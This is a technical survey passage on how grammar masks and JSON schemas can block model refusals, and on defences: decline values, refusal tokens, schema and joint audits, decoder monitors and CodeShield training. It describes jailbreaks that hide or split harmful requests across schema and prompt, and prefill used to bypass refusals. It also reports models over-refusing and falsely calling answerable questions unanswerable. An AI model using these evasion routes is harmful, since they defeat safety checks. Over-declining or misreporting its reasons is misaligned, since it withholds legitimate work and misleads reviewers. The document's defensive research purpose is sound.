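A model given a decline value may use it on cases it could have handled. Ling and colleagues measured this on two sets of 500 true-or-false logic questions, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. With "unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Accuracy fell most for GPT-5.4-nano on the harder set, from 61.9% to 23.2%.

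Adding a fifth "unknown" option made little difference on four-option questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. A yes-or-no loan form looks uncomfortably like the first kind of test. The tomato form, with three possible causes, is perhaps closer to these four-option questions.

When Ling and colleagues replaced "unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Renaming the decline value is therefore unlikely to stop models from overusing it.

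Some of this caution may be reasonable. When the researchers removed "unknown" and asked the same questions again, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would get 50%. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the lender and a wrong one costs $k$. Forcing an answer pays off only if

$$0.66 - 0.34k > 0$$

which means $k$ has to be below about 1.9. If a wrong decision about an applicant does more than twice as much harm as a right one does good, the lender is better off with the abstentions.

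The models' explanations for abstaining were much less reasonable. When asked for a reason, they answered 94.6% to 100% of the time that the question was unanswerable, although every question had an answer. The `reason` field in the decline object is therefore useful for sorting cases, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that "not_enough_information" is accurate. Asking again won't help much, because the models abstained on all three repeats for 66.1% of the questions concerned.

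Larger models seem to do better. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the tendency was strong in the small instruction-tuned versions and much weaker at 26 and 31 billion parameters. The three commercial models are all light versions, as their names suggest, so the figures may overstate the problem for flagship models. The models also chose "unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer than when it wasn't.

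Small models can also decline too rarely. Llama-3.1-8B almost never used the refusal option in the multiple-choice tests. The lender has to count declines on ordinary applications before relying on the decline value. If there are too many, removing the value would only make the model guess again, so the lender can instead narrow the instruction, use a larger model or send those cases to a person.

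### Room before the format begins

A company that runs its own model can use XGrammar-2 to delay enforcing the format until the model opens a tag. This protects refusals only if the tag is optional or the required form includes a decline value. Otherwise, the model can write in its free text that it should decline and still have to answer "yes" or "no" in the form.

Customers of commercial APIs can get a similar effect by making two calls instead of one. The first asks the question in free text, and the second converts the reply to JSON. The JSON schema still needs a value for declining, or the model will have to turn "I can't tell from a name" into "yes" or "no".

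Without a mask, a model can still refuse, but its output breaks the schema more often. In August 2026, Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, with schemas in the prompt and no mask. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed validation. The most common fault was wrapping the JSON in a Markdown code fence, and only 48% of those answers passed after the fence was removed. His schemas had strict rules about identifiers and text length, so simpler schemas would probably do better.

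### Letting the grammar accept a refusal

A grammar can list alternatives, so the server can extend any caller's format to accept a refusal as well. If $L$ is the set of strings the caller's schema allows and $R$ is a set of acceptable refusals, the engine enforces

$$L' = L \cup R$$

For the loan form, $R$ could contain the single sentence "I can't judge that from this information." The mask then allows both the JSON and the start of that sentence. This needs no new training, because the model already puts most of its probability on openings like "I". Using the earlier numbers, and assuming the model's refusal opening matches this one, the allowed share of probability rises from 0.08 to 0.98, and the chance of a refusal after masking is 0.90 / 0.98, or 92%.

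If $R$ allows only one fixed refusal sentence, the mask can force a model to refuse by accident when an ordinary answer starts with the same word. For example, a model that starts to write "I think the answer is no" can produce "I", but the mask then allows only the rest of the refusal. It is better to let $R$ include any prose and have the server check afterwards whether the output is a refusal. If it is, the server can move it to a separate refusal channel. All of this follows from how masks work, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

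### Choosing between "answer" and "decline" with one token

In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) added two tokens to a model's vocabulary, one meaning "refuse" and one meaning "respond", and trained the model on answers that each started with the appropriate token. At run time the model begins its output with one of the two, which makes its decision to refuse or respond explicit.

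The experiment used Llama-3 8B, trained on ordinary chat data plus about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 contrast examples, which are requests that look like ones the model should refuse but that it should answer. Many of the refusals were for reasons other than safety, such as missing information or questions beyond the model's abilities, so the results are relevant to forms like the lender's. The test had 1,000 requests the model should refuse and 379 it should answer.

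Adding the token cut false refusals on the 379 prompts from 18.2% to 13.3% and raised F1, which combines missed and false refusals, from 0.918 to 0.940. The contrast examples mattered more than the token. Without them, the model wrongly refused about a third of the 379 prompts, whether or not it had the token.

The operator can also adjust the decision without retraining. The server reads the probability of the refuse token and refuses if it exceeds a threshold $T$:

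$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > T$$

Lowering the threshold $T$ to 0.1 raised refusals of unsafe requests from 99.5% to 100%, but it also raised false refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%, a poor trade for most businesses. A version with a separate token for each of five kinds of refusal did better. When Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold for only two of those kinds, false refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

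This method is easy to combine with structured output. The server runs one step without the mask and compares the probability of "refuse" with the threshold. If the probability is above the threshold, the server stops and reports a refusal. Otherwise, it turns on the mask and the model fills in the schema.

Jain and colleagues tested only free-text answers, though. After the "respond" token, the model still refused in words in 46 of 323 cases, according to the judge. If a mask had restricted the output to a form, the model could not have written those 46 refusals, so the form after "respond" still needs a decline value.

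A hostile caller might supply the "respond" token to try to skip the model's decision about whether to refuse. Jain and colleagues say API users shouldn't have access to the token, which means the server has to remove it from anything the caller writes.

The model also decides early whether to decline. If the schema acts only as a mask and isn't in the prompt, the model decides before processing any of the schema's text, so it would miss a harmful request hidden there.

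### A refusal token no grammar can block

Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the model refuse at any point in its answer, using refusal tokens that the mask can never remove. They also suggest audit tokens, which the model could emit to flag unsafe content and which the grammar would ignore. They sketch both ideas in a discussion of possible defences, but didn't build or test either one. As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published test of an unblockable refusal token under a grammar.

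Existing engines would need an explicit exception. The definition of the mask in *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026), for example, leaves out special tokens that add no text, and a refusal token would be one of these. With a refusal token $r$, the allowed set becomes

$$c'(x) = c(x) \cup \{r\}$$

The engine must also end the answer as soon as the sampler picks $r$.

The change to the engine is small, but renormalizing the probabilities creates two problems. The first is that masking inflates the probability of $r$ when the other permitted tokens have a low total probability. Suppose a model puts most of its probability on a dollar sign before a price, but the schema requires a bare number, so the other permitted tokens total only 0.01. If $r$ has a probability of 0.001, masking raises it to 0.001 / 0.011, or 9%, even though the only conflict is over formatting. Comparing the unmasked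 probability of $r$ with a threshold, as Jain and colleagues do at the first token, avoids this.

The second problem is that small chances of producing $r$ add up over a long answer. With sampling, a 0.0001 chance at each of 500 tokens means $r$ appears in $1 - 0.9999^{500}$, or about 5%, of answers. Offering $r$ only at the start of each field would reduce the number of chances.

Permitting the token also has little effect until the model has learned to produce it, because before then the model gives it almost no probability.

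### The promise of valid output

All the decoder remedies that return a refusal outside the format weaken a guarantee developers rely on. *Attention Meets Reachability* proves that under an ordinary mask, every finished output matches the format. With $r$ available, a finished output either matches the format or ends in a refusal, and the calling software must handle both cases.

Losing the guarantee of schema-valid output matters less than it sounds, because software already needs a branch for answers that hit the length limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic both let a refusal override the schema. Verma adds that JSON Schema can't express some checks, such as whether a confidence label agrees with a number in another field, so software has to validate the output after generation anyway. Where software can only handle a valid form, a decline value in the schema is the better remedy because it keeps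 the guarantee.

### What a hostile caller can remove

A caller who controls the schema can leave out the decline value, and one who wants a harmful answer will. The repaired loan schema therefore helps the applicant if the lender had left the value out through carelessness, but not if the lender wants the model to answer "no".

| Remedy | Who controls it | Can a hostile caller avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
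| Decline value, `null` or union in the schema | Caller | Yes, by leaving it out |
| Free-text call before the formatted one | Caller | Yes, by skipping it |
| Optional free text before the format | Whoever configures the request | Yes, if the caller can require the form |
| Refusal added to every grammar | Server | Not by editing the schema |
| Refuse-or-respond token | Server | Not if the server blocks the caller from writing it, but the choice may miss harm in the schema |
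| Unblockable refusal token | Server | Not by editing the schema, but untested |

Server-side remedies stay in place whatever schema the caller sends, but they only keep a refusal possible. The model still has to recognise the harm and give the refusal enough probability, and both are less likely when the request looks harmless and the harmful part is in the schema.

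## Checking schemas, requests and outputs for harmful use

How closely a company needs to check a schema depends on who wrote it. The gardening app's schema is part of the app's source code, and its developer has no reason to hide anything in it. If the app let users define their own fields, or loaded schemas from a stranger's server, those schemas could contain harmful content.

### Who wrote the schema

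A developer's own schema deserves about as much trust as the rest of the developer's code. A colleague reviews it and it stays the same until the next release, so one check before each release is enough. That check should mostly look for careless mistakes, such as leaving out a value the model can use to decline. The user's messages still need filtering on every request.

A schema from an end user deserves no more trust than a message from that user. End users often supply schemas in services that extract data from documents, because they want to name their own columns. Any filter that checks their messages should also check the schema's field names, descriptions and allowed values.

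Third-party tools are harder to check because the user may never have seen the schema. An agent can load tool definitions through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software, and a tool's publisher can change a definition at any time. The agent's operator can approve each definition, store a fingerprint of its text, and reject any changed version until someone has reviewed it.

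Many schemas also contain text from more than one author. Suppose the gardening app fills the list of allowed values for `plant` with the names that users have given their own plants. The developer wrote the rest of the schema, but a user can type anything as a plant's name. The developer therefore has to decide whether to trust each string separately, and the code that assembles the schema should run the message filter on every string that came from a user.

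A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic can't tell a schema that a developer's team reviewed from one written a minute ago, but it can vet its customers. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes two models with the same capabilities. Fable 5.1 needs no access approval and runs safety classifiers. Mythos 5.1 is available only to approved customers, and the guide lists the classifiers among the differences between the two.

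### Limits on fixed text

The cheapest check rejects schemas that contain too much fixed text. It takes a few lines of code and no model call.

OpenAI limits a schema to 1,000 enumerated values and 120,000 characters of names and values. Its guide lists these among the size limits and mentions no safety purpose. They would do very little to prevent harmful use, since 120,000 characters is roughly 20,000 English words and a harmful question can fit in under 100 characters.

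A company that knows its own forms can set much tighter limits. The longest allowed value in the tomato form, "nitrogen_shortage", has 17 characters and no spaces. A rule that allows at most 30 characters and no spaces would accept that form and reject any full sentence. It would also reject some harmless forms, such as a survey that lists its answers in full, and it would miss anything harmful that fits in a word or two.

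Zhang and colleagues suggest two other rules that take little computation. One flags schemas with a lot of fixed text relative to their structure, and the other flags schemas that don't fit the prompt, such as an invoice form attached to a question about tomatoes. They expect both rules to raise false alarms, and they didn't test either.

A similar rule for prompts, which blocks those with statistically unusual wording, did badly in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 defences on six small open models. On five of the six models, the rule changed the share of unsafe requests that got through by one percentage point or less, yet it refused a very high share of ordinary questions from real users. Schemas are full of unusual strings, so the same rule would probably do even worse on them.

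### Prefill and forced tool calls

Anthropic used to recommend prefill for skipping preambles, keeping a role-play character consistent and forcing JSON, which took only an opening brace (*Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written for its 2024 models). These uses are harmless, but prefill also lets a caller write the opening tokens of a response, where safety training has most of its effect.

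Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models, along with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, now return an error for prefilled requests, while Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still accept them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists replacements for five uses of prefill. It recommends structured outputs for formatting and says that clear instructions in the user's message are usually enough to overcome unwanted refusals. Developers were evidently using prefill to get past refusals, but the guide doesn't explain why Anthropic withdrew prefill, so a safety motive is only a guess.

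Withdrawing prefill requires honest developers to do some rewriting, and it doesn't remove the need to check schemas. Structured outputs, the recommended replacement for prefill when it is used for formatting, still let the caller choose the field names, which become part of the answer.

Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reject requests that force the model to call a tool, which Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 accepted. This may matter more for refusals. A model forced to call a tool whose form has no decline value is in the same position as with the loan form. With the newer models, the caller has to let the model choose whether to call a tool, so it can decline in ordinary text. Anthropic tells developers to name the tool in the prompt and turn on strict mode. Software that assumed a tool call would always arrive has to handle replies without one. Developers can still require JSON for the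 whole answer, and the schema then still needs a decline value.

### Auditing the schema

Zhang and colleagues audited each schema by sending its text to Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier from Meta. When attacks put the whole harmful request in the schema, the audit cut their average success rate from 95.8% to 7.9%.

The 7.9% success rate is lower than the roughly 21% for asking the same models directly, presumably because Llama Guard also caught requests that the models would have answered. With the audit, attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded on 3.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 1.2% when the model was asked directly. On SorryBench, whose requests are milder, attacks succeeded on 16.6%, compared with 33.9% when the model was asked directly. Whether an audit makes the schema as safe as the prompt depends on the requests, and a company that audits schemas should run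 the same classifier on its prompts.

The audit adds little compute per request because many requests share a schema. A server that stores the grammar it compiles from each new schema can store the audit's verdict with it. When an agent's set of tools keeps changing, the whole set may never repeat, but most of the individual definitions do, so the server can audit each definition once. That would miss harmful text split across two definitions.

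False alarms are also easier to manage for schemas than for requests. As a made-up example, suppose an audit wrongly flags 1% of what it reads. A company with 2,000 schemas would have 20 false alarms to review, once. If the audit read a million requests a day, it would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. The real rate for schemas is unknown, because Zhang and colleagues report detection rates only for attacks. Schemas like the comment moderation form mentioned earlier, whose labels include "threat" and "self-harm", would probably cause false alarms.

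### Auditing the schema and the request together

An audit that reads only the schema fails against attacks that divide the request between the schema and the prompt. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a joint audit, which gives both halves to the auditor at once. They adapted it from an existing defence called SelfDefend. The detection rates below are for AdvBench:

| Auditor | Whole request in the schema, audit reads the schema | Divided request, audit reads the schema | Divided request, audit reads both |
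|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 97.7% | 1.7% | 28.6% |
| Moderation API | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 8.1% | 24.2% |

Reading both halves helped, but the best auditor still missed more than 70% of the divided requests. GPT-4o's rate in the middle column ranged from 5.3% to 17.7%, depending on the version of the attack.

The paper's headline result is that divided requests still succeeded 75.8% of the time on GPT-4o under the joint audit. GPT-4o's detection rate is 24.2% in the table, but a passage in the text reports 18.5% for the audit's best strategy. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without an audit, so a detection rate of 24.2% would reduce that to about 75.6%, and a rate of 18.5% to about 81.3%. The headline figure therefore fits the 24.2% rate, and the 18.5% may come from another configuration or an earlier draft.

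Llama Guard did better in the same table, catching 28.6% of attacks. That would still let through about 71%, so it isn't much protection either.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the success rates under audit by multiplying the undefended rate by the share of attacks the auditor missed. For the schema-only audit, the figures on all five benchmarks match the 1.7% miss-adjusted rate from AdvBench, so they don't show whether the auditor would do better or worse on other kinds of request. The calculation also assumes that the attacks an auditor catches would have succeeded as often as the ones it misses.

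Spreading the request over multiple turns cut GPT-4o's detection rate to 5.3%, because the audit checks one request at a time. Zhang and colleagues think rereading the whole conversation at every turn would take too much compute. A service could avoid the rereading by fixing the schema for the entire conversation, so that every message is audited with it. This should be easy for invoice extraction, where most calls have a single turn, but awkward for agents that pick up new tools as they work.

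Joint audits take more computation than schema audits, even for a single turn. The prompt changes with every request, so the server can't reuse a verdict, and a careful audit needs a capable model. Strict auditors also refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a defence called Self-Defend, which the joint audit appears to adapt. Averaged over their six models, it cut the share of unsafe requests that got through from about 18.5% to about 2.3%, the best result of the 11 defences. But on Gemma-2-9B it could fully refuse more than half of a set of safe prompts, and it substantially lowered accuracy on a knowledge test.

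Those safe prompts deliberately included alarming words, so a gardening app would see far fewer false refusals. A hospital or security company might not, because its ordinary requests closely resemble the test prompts.

### Reading the answer as the model writes it

To answer a request split between the prompt and the schema, the model has to combine the two parts, so its answer may reveal what each part concealed. An output classifier can check for this as the model produces the text.

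When a server streams a chat answer, it has to hold text back until the classifier has checked it, which delays the display. For example, if a model writes 100 tokens a second and the classifier checks every 50, the text appears up to half a second late, plus the time each check takes. Structured output mostly avoids this problem, since a program that needs a complete record has to wait for the last brace anyway. The classifier can run during generation and add only the time of its final check.

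Short values are a bigger problem because an answer like "overwatering" or "yes" is meaningless without the question. A classifier for structured output therefore has to read the request and the schema along with the answer, which makes each check longer.

Zhang and colleagues, who tested the audits, say that major APIs such as OpenAI's and Gemini's often leave out output checks because of delay, cost and false alarms. The companies' own documentation does describe filters that can stop an answer, but it isn't clear how much of the traffic they check. Anthropic's classifiers for Sonnet 5.5 cover cyber harm, biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a category for other harms.

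Anthropic warns that benign work can trigger the category for other harms, but its guide gives no rate. A false alarm in that category is also harder to recover from, because the automatic fallback, which sends a declined request to Sonnet 5, covers only the cyber and competing-model categories. For the other three, the refusal stands unless the developer handles it.

Results for open classifiers are discouraging, although they come from tests on free text. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard to check finished answers, the average share of unsafe requests that got through fell only from about 18.5% to 17.7%. On two models it rose by about two points. A filter that only blocks answers shouldn't raise the rate, so differences of this size are probably noise.

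The scoring may explain part of the weak result. The researchers counted every unsafe request that the model didn't reject as a failure, while Llama Guard judges whether the answer itself is harmful. A vague, harmless answer to a dangerous question would therefore count as a failure even if the classifier was right to let it through. Their summary table also rates the link between this family of defences and false refusals as negligible, but their text lists one member of the family, in which the model examines its own answer, among the defences that often refuse safe prompts.

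### Monitors inside the decoder

A company that runs its own model can look for signs of harm in the model's probabilities during generation, instead of running a separate classifier on the text. Earlier work found that a model's internal activity can indicate harmful content even while the model keeps writing it. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor based on a similar observation, that models sometimes add a warning after a harmful answer.

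At a random 20% of the steps, the monitor appends "Note that this is" to a copy of the unfinished answer. It then measures how much probability the model gives to the words "illegal and unethical" as the continuation. If $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens of those words and $z$ is everything before them, the score is

$$S = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid z, w_{<i})$$

A low score means the words fit the answer well. If the score falls below a threshold, the server stops and returns a fixed refusal. With the threshold of 2.0 that Zhao and colleagues used in tuning, this happens when the tokens' geometric mean probability is above about 13.5%. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the model does the scoring while the original model writes the answer, so the monitor doesn't change the wording of answers that pass.

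Zhao and colleagues tested the monitor on two 7-billion-parameter models with seven prompt-based attacks, each applied to 520 requests. Qwen2.5-7B resisted 31.0% of the attempts without a defence and 95.1% with the monitor. Mistral-7B went from 12.3% to 98.2%. Having the model judge its own finished answer was less effective, at 80.1% for Qwen and 93.6% for Mistral. They describe the monitor's false refusals as low and its delay as more acceptable than that of other detectors.

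None of these attacks used an enforced format. It shouldn't matter that the test phrase isn't valid JSON, because the monitor only reads probabilities and never adds the phrase to the real answer. The random timing might matter, because a value two tokens long has a $0.8^2$, or 64%, chance of containing no check, and Zhao and colleagues found that the signal weakens when the check comes late. For forms, the obvious change would be to check at the end of every field. The fine-tuning data were also chat answers, so the threshold would need to be retuned on JSON.

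A decoder can also remove individual tokens that are likely to lead to an unsafe answer, rather than stop the answer, as in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026). Let $V(x)$ be the probability that the model, continuing from the text $x$, ends with a safe answer. The decoder keeps a token $v$ only if $V(xv)$ is at least some threshold $c$, then rescales the remaining probabilities as a format mask does.

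Their main result limits how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If $p$ is the probability that the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

$$\alpha(c) = \frac{c}{1-c} \; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

where the average runs over prompts that got a safe answer. Suppose the model answers every prompt safely 99% of the time. With $c = 0.5$, the filter disturbs at most about 1% of safe answers. With $c = 0.9$, the limit rises to about 9%. Few safety filters come with any such limit.

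The proof requires the exact value of $V$, but in practice a classifier only estimates it. Einbinder and colleagues restore the guarantee by setting the threshold on a held-out sample of safe answers. For structured output, that sample would have to come from traffic with the same schemas.

Combining this filter with a format mask raises two problems that the proof doesn't cover. First, the proof assumes that at least one safe token is always available. If a lender provides only an applicant's name, both "yes" and "no" may count as unsafe, and the decoder then has no token it can write on the loan form. Adding a decline value to the form fixes this. Second, $V$ is estimated for a model that writes without the mask. A half-written answer may look safe because that model would probably still refuse, but the mask blocks the refusal. $V$ would be too high in those cases, so the classifier has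 to learn from answers written under the mask.

### Answers that look like safety-testing records

Zhang and colleagues object to any check that reads only the finished answer. Companies that test models for safety keep records of harmful questions, the models' answers, and a verdict on each. An attacker can get an answer with the same structure. If the check blocks such records, it blocks legitimate safety work, and if it allows them, it allows the attack.

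The objection is sound for any classifier that sees only the answer, however accurate. It is weaker when the server also has the request. In an ordinary safety review, the tester supplies the harmful text and the model adds a verdict, whereas in an attack the model writes the harmful text. Comparing the request with the answer would therefore distinguish many reviews from attacks, though not when a tester asks the model to write new examples.

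Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking where each token came from, an idea they sketch but don't test. A decoder already has some of this information, because the schema determines a token whenever the mask allows only one, and the model chooses the rest. In the tomato form, the engine could label the braces and field names as the caller's and the contents of `advice` as the model's, and a classifier could then judge the model's part separately.

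Some testers do need a model to write harmful examples. A provider can't identify them from the text alone, so it has to find out who is asking. Anthropic invites people with legitimate security work to apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Verification takes time and covers only those who apply, and anyone using a stolen account would have its owner's permission.

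## Training a model to refuse inside a required format

A schema with a decline value helps only if the model uses it. Most safety training teaches models to refuse with an apology in prose, which a required format may block, so the training also has to cover what the model should do without free text. Zhang, Lu and Li, who tested models under a Python grammar, set that goal for code. The model should refuse in words whenever the output can contain words, and otherwise write code that does no harm. For forms, the goal could look like this:

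| Request | Free text allowed | Form with a decline value | Form without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Answer | Fill in the form | Fill in the form |
| Harmful | Refuse in words | Choose the decline value | Valid but harmless content |
| Too little information | Say so | Choose the decline value | No good option |

The last column shows the limits of training. A programmer will notice an unrelated sorting function, but harmless filler in a form goes into the database as a record. In the original loan form, neither "yes" nor "no" is harmless, so training cannot produce a good answer. Training therefore works best when the format also includes a decline value.

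### Rewards for following the schema

Developers train models to follow schemas, often with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score depends only on the format, a refusal in prose always scores lower than an answer that follows the schema.

Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a small model to turn manufacturing records into JSON with a reward that shows the problem. They compare each answer with a reference answer:

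$$r = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m}{f} + \frac{\min(\ell_a, \ell_g)}{\max(\ell_a, \ell_g)}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of fields whose values match, $f$ is the number of distinct fields across the two objects, and $\ell_a$ and $\ell_g$ are the lengths of the answer and the reference. An answer that doesn't parse as JSON scores 0.

Suppose the tomato form also accepts "cannot_tell", and the reference answer is "overwatering". A model that names the right plant, chooses "cannot_tell" and writes its own advice matches one field of three. If the lengths are equal, it scores (0.33 + 1) / 2, which the algorithm rounds to 0.7. A wrong guess of "nitrogen_shortage" also scores 0.7, and a correct guess scores more, so the model does better on average by guessing. An apology in prose scores zero. Changing the reference answer for unclear cases to "cannot_tell" would fix this, because the same formula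 would then reward declining.

*Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a gentler reward. A validator gives partial credit for the share of an answer's tokens that are correct, and a learned reward model adds a score. LLaMA-3.1-8B produced valid output for 36.5% of the test schemas before training, 60.6% after supervised training on examples, and 79.7% after reinforcement learning.

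The study included no safety test, but it used a tool-calling benchmark that comes close, because some of the requests fit none of the available tools and the right response to those is to call nothing.

| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Correct when no tool fits | Correct when a tool fits |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, schema in the prompt | 60.1% | 36.6% |
| Untrained, official tool format | 37.3% | 80.5% |
| Supervised training | 25.5% | 97.6% |
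| Reinforcement learning | 65.7% | 85.4% |

The 60.1% in the top row overstates that model's ability to decide when not to call a tool. It got only 0.4% of simple tool calls right, so it mostly held back because it couldn't write a valid call. Compared with the official tool format, a fairer baseline, supervised training made the model worse at holding back and reinforcement learning made it much better. Lu and colleagues had added about 62,000 existing examples to the supervised training data, about 50,000 of them from tool-calling collections, and their conversion required a valid JSON object as the answer. A model that sees so many examples ending in a call could easily learn to call a tool every time.

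The smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B didn't show the same recovery. It refused correctly 47.2% of the time after supervised training and 45.0% after reinforcement learning. Its official-format baseline matches a Qwen model's in every column, which looks like a copying error, so the model has no reliable baseline to compare these results with.

Rewarding a model for following a format doesn't necessarily damage its ordinary refusals. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning scores a program can check, improved reasoning without weakening safety. A schema check is a reward of this kind. But a model can keep its free-text refusals and still be unable to refuse within a required format.

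Training can also make the grammar mask less necessary. In *STAGE* (2026), training on text-to-JSON tasks raised exact matches by 36 percentage points and correct values by 22 points when no grammar was applied. Adding a grammar to the trained model then lowered schema validity by four points and correct values by two. A company with such a model could leave the mask off, so the model could refuse in words unless training had taught it to write only JSON.

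The obvious fix is to reward correct refusals too. *AlphaAlign* (2025) does this for free text by combining a format check with a refusal check. The refusal check compares a label for whether the request is harmful with a verifier's classification of whether the answer is a refusal, so the model loses credit for refusing harmless requests as well as for answering harmful ones. To use this with forms, a developer would have to make the verifier recognise decline values such as "cannot_judge", which it would otherwise score as compliance.

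### Practising recovery from a bad start

Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and a format can fix those tokens. Qi and colleagues tried to make the training reach further by adding what they call safety recovery examples. Each example contains a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$ that follows them. The model learns to produce the refusal from that point, while ordinary examples $(x', y')$ preserve its usefulness:

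$$\text{loss} = -\alpha \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\right] - (1 - \alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y' \mid x')\right]$$

The recovery examples had a weight of $\alpha = 0.2$. The method was applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat after its normal training, because Meta's alignment process isn't public and couldn't be repeated from the start. Afterwards, the model's probabilities at later positions in harmful answers differed more from the base model's than before, as intended.

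Recovery examples read oddly as text because the answer changes direction mid-sentence. In JSON, they also have to follow the grammar. When a mask enforces that grammar, a model that has written `{"trustworthy": "` can't switch to an apology, but it can still write "cannot_judge". A recovery example for the loan form should therefore start from a partly completed form and end with a valid one. With the union schema from earlier, the example should show the model choosing "cannot_judge" even after it has written "answered" as the status.

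Later work suggests that recovery is hard to make reliable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* trained models to regain safety they had lost through fine-tuning for a particular task. Its method did substantially better than the comparison methods, but attacks that fixed the opening of the answer still succeeded 44.5% of the time.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach reasoning models to recover from their own unsafe reasoning. A verifier checks the final answer, and the model is rewarded only if the answer is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly. Training on the model's own reasoning avoids relying on bad openings that someone else wrote, which may differ from the mistakes the model makes. For structured output, the model would practise recovering from unsafe forms that it had partly filled in itself.

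An operator may be able to get some of the benefit of recovery training without retraining the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* read signs of harm from the tokens that open an assistant's turn, and found that inserting even one of those tokens worked far better than inserting a line break. A server could insert them into a copy of the unfinished form, where the grammar doesn't apply, and stop the answer if the signs of harm are strong. The server would then make the decision, whereas recovery training changes what the model itself writes.

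### CodeShield

Zhang, Lu and Li built the only published training method that directly targets an enforced grammar, as far as the literature to early October 2026 shows. Their method, CodeShield, teaches an order of preference for responses to malicious coding requests:

$$\text{refusal in words} \succ \text{harmless code} \succ \text{harmful code}$$

Ordinary safety training covers only the refusal and the harmful answer, which isn't enough when the required format rules out a refusal. Suppose a model's response to a malicious request is a refusal with probability 0.980, harmful code with probability 0.018, and harmless code with probability 0.002. Under a grammar that allows only code, the model can't refuse, and because harmful code is nine times as likely as harmless code, the answer is harmful about 90% of the time. More refusal training might raise the probability of refusal to 0.999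 and lower harmful code to 0.0009 and harmless code to 0.0001, but the answer under the grammar would still be harmful 90% of the time. (This is simplified, since a real grammar mask works token by token.) Training has to change the ratio of harmful to harmless code, which the second preference in CodeShield does.

The training data took several steps to build:

1. A language model searched an existing safety dataset for malicious coding requests and found 744. Another model expanded these to 2,000.
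2. For each request, the researchers collected a written refusal and a harmful answer that the model they were training had produced under a grammar.
3. They added five code snippets per request, drawn at random from a public collection of coding examples. The snippets have nothing to do with the request, so they are harmless as answers to it.
4. Each snippet produced two pairs, one that prefers the refusal to the snippet and one that prefers the snippet to the harmful code. That makes 20,000 pairs.
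5. To protect normal ability, they also trained on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks.

The snippets vary because a model that always gives the same safe answer depends on the grammar allowing that answer. GPT-5's placeholder code had this weakness and stopped working under a different grammar.

Training on the pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For a request $p$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

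$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(p, y^+) - s(p, y^-)\big)\right], \qquad s(p, y) = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid p)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid p)}$$

The score $s$ measures how much more likely an answer has become than it was in the original model, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

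The researchers compared CodeShield with a version that used only refusals and harmful code, on the same 502 malicious requests as in their attack tests. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Model | Original, with grammar | Refusal-only training, with grammar | CodeShield, with grammar | CodeShield, no grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
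| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 22.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 4.8% |

Refusal-only training cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's harmful answers from 28.4% to 5.4% in free text but barely helped under the grammar. This is the strongest evidence that a model can learn to refuse in free text without learning to respond safely in a required format. Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem after CodeShield. It gave harmful answers four times as often in free text as under the grammar, so a developer who tested it only under the grammar would miss this.

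The researchers also tested an attacker who could revise the grammar up to ten times per request. The rate of harmful answers stayed between 4.4% and 12.6% across the three models and two benchmarks. The researchers describe this as little increase, but for Qwen2.5-7B the rate on MalwareBench rose from 3.3% to 8.6%. They counted only the answer from the final round, and a real attacker would keep a harmful answer from any round, so the true rate is probably higher.

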